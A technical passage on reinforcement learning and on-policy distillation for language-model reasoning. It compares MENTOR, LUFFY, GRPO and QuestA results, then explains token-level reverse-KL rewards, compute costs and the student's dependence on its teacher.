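On Qwen2.5-7B, MENTOR averaged 46.7%, about 4 points above both GRPO and LUFFY. It also had the highest Pass@32. LUFFY also raised Pass@32 above the original model's level, while GRPO left it unchanged or lowered it. Imitating whole solutions, as LUFFY does, therefore led to less variety than MENTOR's selective guidance but more than GRPO's training on the model's own answers alone. MENTOR requires an expert with the same vocabulary as the policy, and the expert must run throughout generation. To save time, the policy drafts several tokens and the expert checks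 them together.

Another approach is to give the model the beginning of a solution and let it write the rest. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts from the start but once in four from halfway through, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer rises from 0.8% to 90%. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies this idea to hard problems, with prefixes from very old or outside sources. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, QuestA, which supplies the first half of an expert solution, scored 1.3 points higher than GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B but 1.6 points lower on Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the weaker model often couldn't complete the expert's solution.

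### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation reverses the division of labour. The student, which is the model being trained, writes the whole answer, and a stronger teacher only scores it:

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same prefix.
3. Each token receives a reward of log q − log π, where q is the teacher's probability and π is the student's.
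4. The student updates its parameters and samples new answers.

Over a whole answer, these rewards add up to log q(y) − log π(y), so maximising them minimises reverse KL to the teacher. If the teacher's distribution in the four-answer example is (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), the rewards are −0.29 for A, +1.50 for B, −1.61 for C and 0 for D.

The main attraction is detailed feedback, because a teacher gives a 300-token solution 300 rewards, while a check of the final answer gives it only one. Suppose the student makes an error with a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.005. That token gets a reward of −4.6, while correct steps before it may get rewards close to zero. Training that credits each token with only its own reward can then penalise the error without penalising the whole solution. The exact gradient of the whole-answer KL also credits each token with the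 rewards of later tokens, which adds noise but accounts for the effect of early choices on the rest of the answer.

Training on the student's own text also teaches it to continue after its mistakes, which a student trained only on the teacher's answers rarely practises. If the student has a 1% chance per token of writing something the teacher would not, about 95% of its 300-token answers will contain at least one such token.

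Two methods from 2023 established the approach for language models. Agarwal and colleagues introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which can combine student-written answers with a fixed dataset and supports several divergences, including forward and reverse KL. Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM minimised reverse KL with a policy gradient. The choice of divergence still matters when the student writes the text. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* found that reverse KL raised accuracy and lowered entropy, and that these effects did not require prefixes from another source.

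Scoring answers with a teacher four times the student's size roughly doubles the computation per token, compared with reinforcement learning in which checking an answer takes little computation. Reading or writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. An 8-billion-parameter student therefore needs about 16 billion operations to write each token and 48 billion to train on it, while a 32-billion-parameter teacher needs about 64 billion to score it, for a total of 128 billion. The difference in elapsed time is usually smaller, because the teacher can score all the tokens of a finished answer at once while the student has to write them one by one. Distillation saves computation in this example if its more detailed feedback cuts the number of answers needed by over half.

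Training a student to copy answers written by the teacher would take about 112 billion operations per token on the first pass. Later passes would take only 48 billion, and other students could use the same answers. On-policy distillation allows little of this reuse because the student's old answers become stale.

The student also depends heavily on the teacher. Comparing probabilities token by token requires the teacher's probabilities and, in the simplest version, a shared vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, including its errors and lack of variety. If the teacher gives B, a correct answer, a probability of only 0.01, B gets a reward of −2.3 in the four-answer example. A verifiable reward could counteract this, but only on tasks where a program can check the answer.

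A teacher also can't easily introduce an answer that the student almost never gives, because reverse KL raises the probability of rare answers very slowly. Supervised training on some of the teacher's own answers beforehand can help the student produce useful attempts for the teacher to score. The scores can become less reliable after a serious mistake, because a teacher given a false statement may assign high probability to text that continues to treat it as true.
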